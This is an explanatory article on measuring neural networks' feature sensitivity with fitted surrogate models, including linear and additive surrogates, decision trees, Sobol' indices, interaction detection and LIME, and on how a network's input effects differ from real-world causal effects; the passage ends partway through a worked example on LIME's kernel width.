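# Measuring the feature sensitivity of neural networks with fitted surrogate models, and what it shows about causation

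## What does it mean to measure a network's sensitivity with a surrogate?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets the parameters so that the function's outputs come close to the right answers on a collection of examples. A bank may use a network to turn an application form into a credit score, and a hospital may use one to turn test results into a risk of readmission. People who rely on such a network often want to know how its output depends on each input. This is hard to learn from the parameters, because every output depends on thousands or even billions of them. A common solution is to fit a much simpler model, called a surrogate, to the network's outputs and examine how the surrogate depends on each input. Engineers have long done the same with slow computer simulations, calling the simpler model an emulator, metamodel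 or response surface.

Write the network as a function $f$ and its input as a list of named features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_p)$, such as age, income and postcode. A query is one input given to the network to obtain its output. After $n$ queries an analyst holds $n$ pairs, each made of an input $x^{(i)}$ and the network's output $f(x^{(i)})$. The surrogate $g$ is a model of some simple type, perhaps a linear formula or a small decision tree, that comes as close as it can to those pairs. For a linear surrogate, fitting usually means choosing the coefficients $b_0, b_1, \dots, b_p$ that minimise

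$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( f(x^{(i)}) - b_0 - b_1 x_1^{(i)} - \dots - b_p x_p^{(i)} \right)^2 .$$

This sum does not include the true outcomes (whether the borrower repaid, whether the patient came back). So if the network is wrong about borrowers, a good surrogate will be wrong in the same way.

### Fidelity to the network, accuracy about the world

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) shows the difference by fitting two models of the same simple type to the same records. The first, called the mimic model, is trained to predict the scores that an opaque system gave. The second is trained to predict what actually happened. Each is essentially a sum of one curve per feature, so an analyst can directly compare the two curves for a feature such as age. One case was a score that the Chicago Police Department used to rate a person's chance of being involved in a shooting, as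 victim or offender. The released data contain 16 features, and the department says that its score uses only 8 of them. The mimic model gave no importance to the other 8, which agrees with the department's account. The outcome model did give importance to these unused features, which include race and sex, because they carry information about shootings. Someone who had fitted only the outcome model would have been misled about which features the score uses.

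How closely the surrogate reproduces the network's outputs on a stated set of inputs is its fidelity. The usual measure is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \left( f(x^{(i)}) - g(x^{(i)}) \right)^2}{\sum_i \left( f(x^{(i)}) - \bar{f} \right)^2},$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the average of the network's outputs on those inputs. A value of 1 means exact agreement. At 0 the surrogate does no better than answering with the average every time, and it can do worse than that, in which case $R^2$ is negative.

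$R^2$ is also the usual measure of how well a model predicts true outcomes, so the two uses are easy to confuse. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, reports both for a network trained to predict medical insurance costs. A linear surrogate reached a fidelity of 0.92 to the network. Against the actual costs, the network scored 0.87, an ordinary linear regression trained on those costs scored 0.78, and the surrogate scored only 0.67. So the surrogate captured most of the variation in the network's outputs but predicted insurance costs less accurately than the ordinary regression. The network's advantage over a linear model came from the small part of its behaviour that the surrogate missed.

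The "stated set of inputs" also matters, because a single fidelity figure for all the data can hide differences between parts of it. In a second experiment, on Californian house prices, Eshbaugh found a fidelity of about 0.65 over the middle 80% of the income range but only 0.29 in the lowest tenth, where the network's behaviour was far from linear.

Two models can agree on outputs without agreeing on which inputs produce them. The best direct measurement of this is in *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), which uses "surrogate" to mean an open language model that stands in for a closed one, with no fitting. The study compared eleven models on yes-or-no reading questions, then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how each model's answer shifted. For the median pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.72 between their answers and 0.45 between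 their shifts. The same gap can occur with a fitted surrogate, so a high $R^2$ is only a first check.

### Three ways to measure sensitivity

"Sensitivity" here means how much the network's output changes as a feature varies, or how much of the output's variance the feature accounts for. At least three different numbers fit this definition.

The slope at a point is the partial derivative $\partial f / \partial x_j$, the rate at which the output changes when feature $j$ moves by a very small amount from where it is now. The change between two chosen values is $f$ with $x_j = b$ minus $f$ with $x_j = a$, the other features staying put. The share of output variance belongs to a whole population of inputs. When the features vary independently, it is

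$$S_j = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\left( \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid x_j] \right)}{\operatorname{Var}\left( f(x) \right)} .$$

The numerator measures how much the average output varies across values of $x_j$, where each average is over all inputs with the same value of $x_j$.

A hypothetical insurer's network shows how much measures of sensitivity can differ. The network sets the premium at £500, plus £300 for smokers, plus £200 for anyone over 60. Half the customers smoke. Half are 45 years old and half are 70, independently of smoking. For a customer of 70, the slope with respect to age is zero, because a small change in age doesn't affect the premium. Changing age from 45 to 70 raises the premium by £200. Age accounts for 31% of the variance in premiums (10,000 out of 32,500, in squared pounds) and smoking for the rest. If only one customer in a hundred were 70, the change from 45 to 70 would still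 add £200, but age's share of the variance would fall to about 2%.

A linear surrogate hides these differences. Fitted to the insurer's premiums, it would give age a coefficient of £8 a year, which is £200 spread over 25 years. Its slope would be the same at every age, including 70, where the network's slope is zero. Multiplying that coefficient by 25 gives the right change between the two ages, but from 45 to 50 the surrogate's premium would rise by £40 while the network's stays the same.

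Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, similarly distinguish feature effects, which have a direction and a size, from feature importance, which measures a feature's contribution to the variance of the predictions or to the model's accuracy. Slopes and changes are effects. A variance share is an importance and has no sign, so you can't tell from a share of 31% for age whether older customers pay more or less. Some methods instead produce an attribution, which is the share of one prediction that the method assigns to a feature. A large attribution does not guarantee that editing the feature would have a particular effect. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) points out that changing a highly ranked feature may be neither sufficient nor necessary to get a different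 result.

### Why fit a surrogate at all?

An analyst who can query the network doesn't need a surrogate to test one field for one applicant, because editing the field and comparing the outputs is simpler. Testing every combination of twenty yes-or-no features, however, would take $2^{20}$ queries, a little over a million. Editing one feature at a time takes only 21 queries, but the result describes a single starting point and misses interactions between features. A linear surrogate of twenty features has 21 coefficients, which a few hundred well-spread queries are often enough to estimate. It also misses interactions unless the analyst adds terms for them, but its fidelity gives some indication of how much is missing. When each query costs money or takes minutes of computing time, needing hundreds of queries instead of a million can determine whether the study is feasible.

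Another reason to use a surrogate is lack of access to the network's parameters. Someone who holds them can compute the network's slopes exactly, by differentiation, but an outsider usually sees only outputs. Chlenski and colleagues note that the public interfaces of most widely used language models reveal, at best, the log-probabilities of a few likely next words. They had to leave the Claude and GPT-5 families out of their comparison because those interfaces didn't provide even these. Tan and colleagues could not query the systems they audited at all, so they fitted their mimic models to files of scores that the systems had already given. One file, from the online lender Lending Club, covered loans from 2007 to 2011 and included the company's risk ratings and a record of who defaulted. In the actual defaults, a home mortgage added more risk for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the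 American subprime crisis, than for later ones. The mimic model had the same interaction between mortgage and year of issue, but over a much narrower range, which may mean that the company updated its ratings cautiously. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this is a guess, but nobody outside the company could have made it by looking at single scores.

Another reason to use a surrogate is to get a short answer. Tan and colleagues also tried their method on a known formula for the chance that a person stopped by the New York police carries a weapon, which gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in the clothing. From 126,457 scored records with 40 features each, the mimic model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and zero for everything else. This case was easy because the hidden system was itself a short sum. A neural network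 seldom is, so its surrogate usually leaves something out.

### A lender, two fields and three questions

Take a lender whose network reads two fields, postcode and income, but computes its score from the postcode alone. The score is supposed to be the probability that the applicant will repay. Everyone from the north of the town gets 0.90 and everyone from the south 0.60. Two hundred people apply:

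| Postcode | Income £20,000 | Income £40,000 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 80 applicants | 20 applicants | 0.60 |
| North | 20 applicants | 80 applicants | 0.90 |

The weight a surrogate gives to income depends on which other features it includes. If the analyst gives a linear surrogate both income and postcode, it fits the network exactly, with a fidelity of 1. The score is 0.60, plus 0.30 for a northern postcode and nothing for income. If the analyst's file has no postcodes, the surrogate adds 0.18 for the higher income, because the average score is 0.84 among applicants on £40,000 and 0.66 among those on £20,000. Its fidelity is then 0.36. This is an accurate summary of the file, but income has a weight only because most of the high earners live in the north and the postcode is missing. Correlation between features can distort a surrogate even when it includes all of them.

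To test whether editing the income field changes the score, the analyst can query the network twice for the same southern applicant, once with £20,000 in the field and once with £40,000. The score is 0.60 both times. The input effect is the change in the network's output when one input is set to another value and the other inputs are left alone. It is zero for income, whatever the surrogate's coefficient, and 0.30 for postcode.

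A feature's real-world effect is the change in the actual outcome when the quantity it records is changed. Querying the network cannot measure this effect, because it depends on the person's finances and the network only maps fields to scores. Income has an input effect of zero here, but its real-world effect may well be large, since a borrower with an extra £20,000 a year has more left over when the instalment falls due. A move across the town boundary changes the postcode and raises the score by 0.30, but it may do nothing for the borrower's ability to pay.

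Statisticians have a notation for the change that the last question imagines. An intervention sets a quantity to a chosen value from outside, overriding whatever would normally have determined it, and $do(X = x)$ stands for the intervention that sets $X$ to $x$. With $Y$ for the outcome, the average real-world effect of moving $X$ from $a$ to $b$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X = b)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X = a)] .$$

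In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) use this expression to rank features by the effect that manipulating them would have. In their standard comparison, $a$ is one standard deviation below the feature's average and $b$ is one standard deviation above it.

The "do" is essential because, without it, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = £40{,}000]$ is the repayment rate among people who happen to earn £40,000, and they may differ from lower earners in other ways. A long illness, for instance, can both reduce a person's earnings and bring bills that make missed payments more likely. A confounder is a factor like this, which influences both a feature and the outcome and so makes them vary together. Because of it, part of the gap in repayment between high and low earners would remain even if everyone received the same pay. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng,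 Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the textbook example of ice cream and drownings. Both rise in hot weather, so a model trained on sales figures can predict more drownings when given higher sales, even though closing the ice-cream stalls would not prevent any drownings.

The literature is inconsistent about which of these effects to call "causal". Cheng and colleagues call the input effect a "model intervention effect" and describe it as inherently associational, because a trained model reflects associations in its data. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) treats attribution methods as studies of the causal effect of inputs on outputs, but warns that a model's causal structure is easily confused with that of the phenomenon it models. The two descriptions are compatible, because editing the field causes the network's output to change, and how it changes depends on associations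 learned in training. Inferring a real-world effect from this change requires further assumptions about what causes what.

A model can predict an outcome accurately and still misrepresent what causes it. Molnar and colleagues simulated data with known causal links and fitted a linear model to the outcome with an $R^2$ of 0.943. All five features received coefficients of about a third, positive or negative, although three of them had no causal influence on the outcome. Flaxman and colleagues illustrate the opposite error, in which a feature that does affect the outcome gets a low attribution. The feature acts on the outcome only through a second feature, so a model given both can predict from the second alone, even though manipulating the first would change the outcome a good deal.

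A real rise in income can also change the lender's score in a way that editing the income field does not. Molnar and colleagues point out that an intervention on one variable may shift other features too. If the southern applicant gets a better job, moves north and applies again, the new score is 0.90. The input effect of income is still zero, because the change in the postcode field raised the score.

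## How does one surrogate describe a network over all its inputs?

A global surrogate is one simple model that an analyst fits to a network's outputs across its whole range of inputs. Machine-learning researchers also call this procedure model distillation (*Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, 2023). The analyst chooses a distribution of inputs, runs the network on a sample from it, and fits the surrogate to the outputs. The analyst then checks how closely the surrogate matches the network on new inputs and reads the sensitivities off the surrogate.

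A toy network is enough to follow these steps by hand. It has two inputs, each either −1 or +1, and computes

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 2x_2 + x_1 x_2 .$$

The last term is an interaction, which means the effect of one input depends on the value of the other. Raising $x_1$ from −1 to +1 adds 4 to the output when $x_2$ is +1 and nothing when $x_2$ is −1.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Network | Linear surrogate |
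|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| +1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | 4 | +3 |

### Choosing the inputs and testing the fit

If the two inputs are independent and each value is equally common, the network's outputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 6. The best linear surrogate is then $x_1 + 2x_2$. It is off by 1 on every input, so its fidelity is $R^2 = 1 - 1/6 = 5/6$. Despite this fairly high fidelity, the surrogate always predicts that raising $x_1$ adds 2 to the output, which never happens in the network.

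The coefficients also depend on the chosen distribution. Suppose $x_2$ is +1 in nine inputs out of ten. The coefficient of $x_1$ then rises from 1 to 1.8, even though the network is unchanged, because the cases in which $x_1$ matters have become more common.

The network's training data is the obvious source of inputs, but a small dataset provides too few, so analysts often generate more. They can draw each feature separately from its own distribution, but this can produce combinations that never occur, such as a twenty-year-old with thirty years of work experience. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, instead fit a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to the data and draw new inputs from the clusters, which preserves some of the correlation between features.

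The test of fidelity needs fresh queries because a surrogate with enough coefficients can match any outputs it was fitted to. A linear surrogate of the toy network has three coefficients. Fitting it to the first three rows of the table gives $-1 + x_2$, which reproduces all three outputs exactly. For the fourth row it gives 0, where the network gives 4. Le Gratiet, Marelli and Sudret (2016), in *Metamodel-based sensitivity analysis*, warn that the error on the fitted queries tends to zero as the number of coefficients approaches the number of queries, while the true error doesn't. Their rule of thumb is two to three queries per coefficient. When queries take too much computation to set some aside, they leave out one at a time, refit the surrogate to the rest and measure its error on the one left out. For a least-squares fit, a formula gives all these errors without refitting.

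A perfect fidelity score shows only that the surrogate matches the network on the tested inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts this empirical fidelity with surrogates that provably match the original model on every input. Such surrogates exist for some models, but proving the match takes a lot of computation. Even deciding whether a given decision tree is equivalent to an ensemble of trees is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases.

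Fidelity can also hold steady where the network becomes less accurate. Eshbaugh trained the Californian house-price network only on the middle 80% of incomes. In the highest tenth of incomes, the linear surrogate's fidelity was still about 0.65, but the surrogate predicted the real prices better than the network did, with a typical error of 0.84 compared with the network's 0.93.

### Coefficients and curves

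The coefficient $b_j$ of a linear surrogate is the change in its output for one extra unit of feature $j$. A coefficient per pound of income can't be compared with one per year of age until each is multiplied by its feature's standard deviation, which removes the feature's units. If the features are independent, squaring the result and dividing by the variance of the network's output gives the share of that variance that the feature's linear term accounts for. In the toy network these shares are 1/6 for $x_1$ and 4/6 for $x_2$, and they add up to the surrogate's fidelity of 5/6.

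A straight line describes a network badly when a feature's effect changes direction. Eshbaugh trained a network on noisy values of $x \sin(x)$ for $x$ between −4 and 4, and the network predicted them with an $R^2$ of 0.98. The linear surrogate's fidelity to the network was −0.01. The function has the same value at $x$ and $-x$, so its slopes on either side of zero cancel out and the best-fitting line is flat. Someone who read only the line's coefficient would conclude that the network ignores its only input.

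An additive surrogate avoids this failure by replacing each straight line with a curve:

$$g(x) = b_0 + h_1(x_1) + h_2(x_2) + \dots + h_p(x_p) .$$

The height of $h_j$ at a given value is the feature's contribution to the output at that value. For the insurer's network described earlier, fitted over customers of every age, the curve for age would be flat up to 60, jump by £200 and then be flat again. Each feature's contribution can still be read separately from the others. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) fits surrogates of this kind to neural networks and describes this as an advantage over decision trees, which don't directly provide each feature's contribution.

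The same work explains that when a surrogate has no interaction terms, its curves absorb as much of an interaction as a sum of curves can represent, and the rest remains as error. For example, a fraud detector might give 1 when an order is both large and sent to a new address, and 0 otherwise. If half the orders are large and, independently, half go to new addresses, the best additive surrogate starts at −0.25 and adds 0.5 for each of the two features. Its fidelity is 2/3. The detector reacts to a large order only if the address is new, so a reader would be wrong to conclude from the curves that a large order is suspicious in itself. Surrogates called GA2Ms add a few two-feature terms to the curves, and one such term would make the fit exact both here and in the toy network.

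### Decision trees

A decision tree represents interactions without extra terms. It sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions, called splits, and gives one output to all the inputs in the same final group, called a leaf. For the toy network, the best first split is on whether $x_2$ is +1, because it removes 4 of the 6 units of variance, while a split on $x_1$ would remove only 1. The tree outputs −2 if $x_2$ is not +1, and otherwise uses a second split, on $x_1$, to separate outputs of 0 and 4. These two splits reproduce the network exactly, and $x_1$ appears only on the branch where changing it affects the output.

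Trees are also among the oldest surrogates of neural networks. In ordinary tree-building, each split divides the data, so the lower splits rest on very few examples. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik addressed this problem in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their algorithm, TREPAN, gets more examples by querying the network. At each node, it generates inputs that satisfy all the splits above, drawing each feature from its own distribution, until it has at least 1,000 cases from which to choose the next split.

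TREPAN extends the tree at the node where the gain in fidelity could be greatest. It scores each node by multiplying the fraction of inputs that reach it by the fraction of those on which the tree and network disagree. A node with 10% of the inputs and 50% disagreement (0.05) is therefore split before one with 40% of the inputs and 10% disagreement (0.04). A split can also be a condition of the form "at least two of these three statements are true", which would otherwise take several ordinary splits.

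With at most 15 splits, the trees gave the same answer as the network on 94.1% of test cases for heart disease, 95.9% for votes in the US Congress, and 92.4% and 85.7% for two tasks of recognising DNA regions. These percentages are not comparable with $R^2$, because a tree that always gave the network's most common answer would agree with it on many cases. The networks were also small, with a single hidden layer of at most 40 units.

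The extracted trees also predicted the true outcomes better than trees trained directly on the data. For heart disease, the extracted trees were 81.8% accurate, the directly trained trees 71.0%, and the network 84.5%. Eshbaugh's linear surrogate of insurance costs, however, predicted less accurately than a regression fitted to the real costs. The results probably differ because the heart-disease data covered only 303 patients, and the network could label as many more cases as the tree needed. A linear model of a few features gains much less from extra cases.

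Bastani and colleagues generate inputs at each node in a similar way, from their fitted clusters. They tested the method on five neural networks, three of which classified patients. They measured fidelity to those three by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The scores ranged from 0.842 for prostate cancer to 0.997 for skin diseases. A standard tree algorithm without the extra queries scored 0.820 and 0.964 on the same two networks.

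They also extracted ten trees from a single random forest that predicts diabetes risk and compared them node by node. With 2,000 queries for each split, 52% of corresponding nodes had the same split, and with 20,000 it was 67%. An older method that generated inputs less efficiently reached only 22% and 25%. So even with 20,000 queries, about a third of the splits depended on the random sample. Any particular split may be one of several that would have worked about as well, and extracting the tree a few times is an easy way to check.

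### Emulators and Sobol' indices

Engineers who study slow simulations usually want to know which uncertain input contributes most to the uncertainty of the result. They answer with Sobol' indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. The first-order index of a feature is the variance share $S_j$ defined earlier. The total index adds every interaction in which the feature takes part:

$$S_j^{T} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[ \operatorname{Var}\left( f(x) \mid x_{-j} \right) \right]}{\operatorname{Var}\left( f(x) \right)} ,$$

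where $x_{-j}$ stands for all the features except $j$. The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when every other feature is held fixed.

In the toy network with $x_2$ fixed at −1, the output doesn't vary. With $x_2$ fixed at +1, it is 0 or 4, a variance of 4. These variances average 2, and the output's total variance is 6, so the total index of $x_1$ is 1/3. With $x_1$ fixed at −1 or +1, the variances are 1 and 9, which average 5, so the total index of $x_2$ is 5/6. The first-order indices are 1/6 for $x_1$ and 2/3 for $x_2$. For each input, the total index is 1/6 higher than the first-order index because it includes the interaction's share of the variance. The total indices add up to more than 1 because they count that share twice.

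Estimating these indices directly takes about 1,000 to 10,000 model runs per index, according to Le Gratiet and colleagues. Fitting an emulator takes far fewer runs, and the analyst then computes the indices from the emulator.

One common emulator, the polynomial chaos expansion, approximates the network by a weighted sum of polynomials:

$$f(x) \approx \sum_{\alpha} c_\alpha \Psi_\alpha(x) .$$

Each $\Psi_\alpha$ is a product of polynomials in single features, and each polynomial is chosen to match its feature's distribution. Legendre polynomials match a uniform distribution, and Hermite polynomials match a normal one. With this choice, every $\Psi_\alpha$ except the constant has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two are correlated. The variance of the whole sum is therefore the sum of the squared coefficients, leaving out the constant's. The first-order index of $x_j$ is the sum of the squared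 coefficients of the terms that contain $x_j$ alone, divided by that variance. The total index is the same ratio computed with all the terms in which $x_j$ appears.

The toy network has this form. Its terms $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1 x_2$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their coefficients are 1, 2 and 1. The squared coefficients, 1, 4 and 1, add up to the output variance of 6. The first-order index of $x_1$ is 1/6 and its total index is (1 + 1)/6, as before. This calculation requires independent inputs. When inputs are correlated, the terms are correlated too, and their squared coefficients no longer add up to the variance.

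A real network has no such exact formula, and the number of polynomial terms grows quickly with the number of features and the degree. Three features with polynomials up to the fourth degree need 35 coefficients, while fifteen features and the fifth degree need 15,504. Specialised algorithms keep only the terms that matter, and in engineering problems most coefficients are often close to zero. *Deep Polynomial Chaos Expansion* (2025) stacks the polynomials in layers to represent exponentially many terms compactly while still computing Sobol' indices exactly. On test functions with known indices, this method reproduced them faithfully. Ordinary neural networks used as emulators, whose indices have to be estimated by random sampling, gave only rough values even with far more computing.

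Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos*, applied the standard expansion to a network of 11.7 million parameters that looks for defects in photographs of welds. Instead of treating the 50,176 pixels as features, they took one photograph and varied its brightness, rotation and tilt. They queried the network on 1,000 altered versions and fitted polynomials up to the fourth degree to the log-odds of its answer. The relative error was 0.057, and the variance divided as follows:

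| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Tilt alone | 0.370 |
| Brightness alone | 0.171 |
| Rotation alone | 0.110 |
| Brightness and tilt | 0.162 |
| Rotation and tilt | 0.096 |
| Brightness and rotation | 0.030 |
| All three together | 0.061 |

The rows that include tilt add up to a total index of 0.69, against 0.42 for brightness and 0.30 for rotation. Interactions account for 35% of the variance, which an additive surrogate would have missed. In a second test, on a network that checks brand emblems in BMW's car plants, the team took 100 real photographs under different lighting and at different angles. The interaction of brightness and rotation had the largest share of the variance, 0.403. For the weld network, the "whole range of inputs" is every altered version of a single picture, so another weld could have quite different indices.

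A Gaussian process is an emulator that also estimates its own error. It treats the network as an unknown function drawn at random from a large family in which nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs. After some queries, only the functions that agree with the observed outputs remain. Their average is the prediction, and their spread measures its uncertainty. The spread grows with distance from the queries, so it also shows where another query would help. Le Gratiet and colleagues caution that Sobol' indices computed from the average function alone may be biased. Computing them over all the remaining functions avoids the bias and gives each index an error bar. The result still depends on how smooth the analyst assumes the network is.

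### Finding interactions from slopes

A Sobol' index gives the size of an interaction but not its direction. Second derivatives give the direction. In the toy network, the slope with respect to $x_1$ is $1 + x_2$, which increases by 1 for each unit of $x_2$, so the two inputs reinforce each other.

This method works poorly on many neural networks because they consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive signal unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The function such a network computes is made of linear pieces. Its slope is constant within each piece and jumps at the borders, so the second derivative is zero almost everywhere, even if the features interact strongly.

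In *Second Glance* (2024), Shahid, Rahulamathavan and Dogan compute the first network's slopes at every data point, then train a second network to predict those slopes from the inputs. The second network smooths the jumps in the slopes, and its own slopes serve as the missing second derivatives.

They tested the method on two public datasets, using five features from each. One has 41,188 records from a bank's telephone campaigns and is used to predict who will open a term deposit. The other has 30,162 records of American adults and is used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The first network was right in 88.9% of cases on the bank data and 73.1% on the income data. The second network predicted the first network's slopes with an $R^2$ of 0.914 on the bank data and 0.826 on the income data. This is good evidence that the second network learned the slopes, but the interactions are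 derivatives of those slopes, and a close fit to a function doesn't guarantee a close fit to its derivatives.

Shahid and colleagues checked the signs of their interactions against those from SHAP, a widely used attribution method, applied to a different model trained on the same data. The signs agreed in 45.4% of cases for the bank data and 50.4% for the income data. Shahid and colleagues say this validates the method, because random signs would match half the time with a probability of only about 0.01%, but that is roughly the chance that twelve or thirteen particular signs all match. Random signs match about half the time on average, so the comparison doesn't support the method. It doesn't refute it either, since two models trained on the same data may contain different interactions. A better test would use the first network. Four queries would be enough to measure one feature's effect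 before and after another feature is raised, and in the toy network that effect is 4 in one case and 0 in the other.

In *SAILS*, Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026) also fit surrogates to a model's slopes, but use additive models instead of a second network. They divide the range of one feature into intervals, query the model at both ends of each interval with the other features unchanged, and treat the difference as the local slope. Within each interval, an additive surrogate then predicts the slope from the remaining features. If the slope varies with temperature, for example, the feature interacts with temperature, and the surrogate's curve for temperature shows how. A poor fit suggests that three or more features interact at once. In simulations, the method worked for pairs of features but was less reliable when features were strongly correlated or interacted in larger groups.

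### What the average hides

Heiß and colleagues illustrate the need for such tools with an artificial model of electricity demand, in which demand has an extra wave over the course of the day only on weekdays. A curve of demand by hour, averaged over all days, shows this wave at half its height, which is wrong for both weekdays and weekends.

The loss is greatest when the effects have opposite signs. Suppose a hospital's network computes a risk score of 30, plus 10 for patients with a recent admission and minus 10 for the rest. It also adds 1 for patients over 65 who take a certain drug and for younger patients who don't, and subtracts 1 for everyone else. Half the patients have had a recent admission, half are over 65 and half take the drug, all independently. Changing the drug input from "no" to "yes" then raises the score by 2 for patients over 65 and lowers it by 2 for younger ones. The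 average change is zero, so a linear surrogate gives the drug a coefficient of zero, an additive surrogate gives it a flat curve, and its first-order Sobol' index is zero. The surrogates' fidelity doesn't reveal the missing effect, because recent admissions account for 100 of the 101 units of variance and $R^2$ is 0.99. The drug's total index is not zero, but at 0.01 it would be easy to overlook.

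Fidelity can also differ between groups of people. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) fitted additive models and small trees to opaque classifiers and compared the fidelity in different subgroups with the average. The gaps ranged from zero to 13.5%, and gaps remained when the classifiers were trained on equal numbers of people from each subgroup. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) therefore recommends marking the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable and reporting how many test cases have an acceptable local fit.

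In the hospital example, one linear surrogate for patients over 65 and another for younger patients would each match the network exactly, and their drug coefficients would have opposite signs. But the analyst would have to know to divide the patients by age, and a real network may need many such divisions. The alternative is to describe the network only near one case of interest, where a simple surrogate can usually reach higher fidelity than it can over all inputs.

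## How does LIME explain a single prediction?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the best-known method of describing how a network behaves near one case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it for text and image classifiers. LIME makes altered copies of the case, runs the network on them, and fits a small linear surrogate to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. It is called model-agnostic because, like the global surrogates, it needs only the network's outputs.

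### The algorithm

LIME first represents the case as a list of parts that a person can recognise, called interpretable features. These are words in a text, or superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) in an image. LIME marks each part 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, so the original case is a row of ones.

Next, LIME decides at random how many parts to keep and which ones. It deletes the other words from a text, or paints the other superpixels grey. Each altered copy then has two forms, a row of zeros and ones $z'$ and a real input $z$ that the network can read. LIME queries the network for $f(z)$, usually the probability of one class, and gives the copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original $x$:

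$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left( -\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2} \right) .$$

This formula is the kernel, and $\sigma$ is its width. A copy at distance $\sigma$ gets a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance gets 0.02. Ribeiro and colleagues measure $D$ by the angle between word lists for text and by ordinary straight-line distance for images. The surrogate $g$ is the linear formula that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z) \left( f(z) - g(z') \right)^2$$

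while using at most $K$ features. Trying every set of $K$ features would take too long, so LIME picks them with the lasso, a regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. It then refits the chosen features by weighted least squares and reports their coefficients.

Suppose a network estimates the probability that a review is positive, and the review is "not bad". Keeping or deleting each word gives four versions of the review. In this example, LIME samples each version equally often, and its kernel width is set so that each deleted word divides a version's weight by four.

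| Version | Network's output | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | 0.8 | 1 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 1/4 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | 1/4 |
| no words | 0.5 | 1/16 |

The best-fitting surrogate adds 0.54 for "not" and 0.24 for "bad", with a constant of about −0.01. The coefficient for "bad" is a weighted average of two effects. The word adds 0.4 to the output when "not" is present and subtracts 0.4 when it isn't, and the kernel gives these effects weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The coefficient is therefore smaller than the input effect of "bad", which is the 0.4 drop in output when the word is deleted from the actual review. With a very wide kernel, all four versions would count equally, the two effects would cancel, and the coefficient for "bad" would be zero.

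Ribeiro and colleagues used such a list of words to examine a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. It was right on 94% of messages that it had not seen in training. For one message, however, the most important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. The classifier had learned a pattern that would not hold outside this collection, and the problem could not be seen from its accuracy score.

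The choice of parts also limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The sepia tone is in every superpixel, so a list of which superpixels are present or absent can't explain the label.

### What changes for tables

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how LIME's standard software handles tables of numbers, which have no words to delete. The software divides each feature into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data. For each new sample, it picks one bin per feature at random, then draws a value inside that bin from a truncated bell curve. The interpretable feature is 1 if the sample falls in the same bin as the case being explained and 0 if it doesn't. Each coefficient therefore applies to a condition such as "income is between £28,000 and £41,000", not to income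 in general.

The software draws each feature separately, so it can produce the impossible combinations mentioned earlier. It also uses only the bins that the case's values fall into, not the exact values. Two applicants in the same bins therefore get the same explanation, apart from random variation, even if the network gives them different scores. Applicants who are almost identical can get quite different explanations if a bin's edge falls between them.

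The squared distance $D^2$ between a sample and the case is the number of features whose bins differ, and the kernel is $\exp(-D^2 / 2\nu^2)$, where $\nu$ is the kernel width.

### How local is "local"?

The width can reverse the sign of an explanation. Take the function $f(x) = x^3 - x$ and the case $x = 0$, where the true slope is −1. An analyst draws samples from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, and fits a straight line to the outputs. The slope of that line is the covariance of $x$ and $f(x)$ divided by the variance of $x$. For this distribution the average of $x^2$ is $s^2$ and the average of $x^4$ is $3s^4$, so

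$$\text{slope} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x^4] - \mathbb{E}[x^2]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]} = \frac{3s^4 - s^2}{s^2} = 3s^2 - 1 .$$

| Standard deviation $s$ | Fitted slope | Fidelity $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.97 | 0.999 |
| 0.3 | −0.73 | 0.92 |
| 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.56 |

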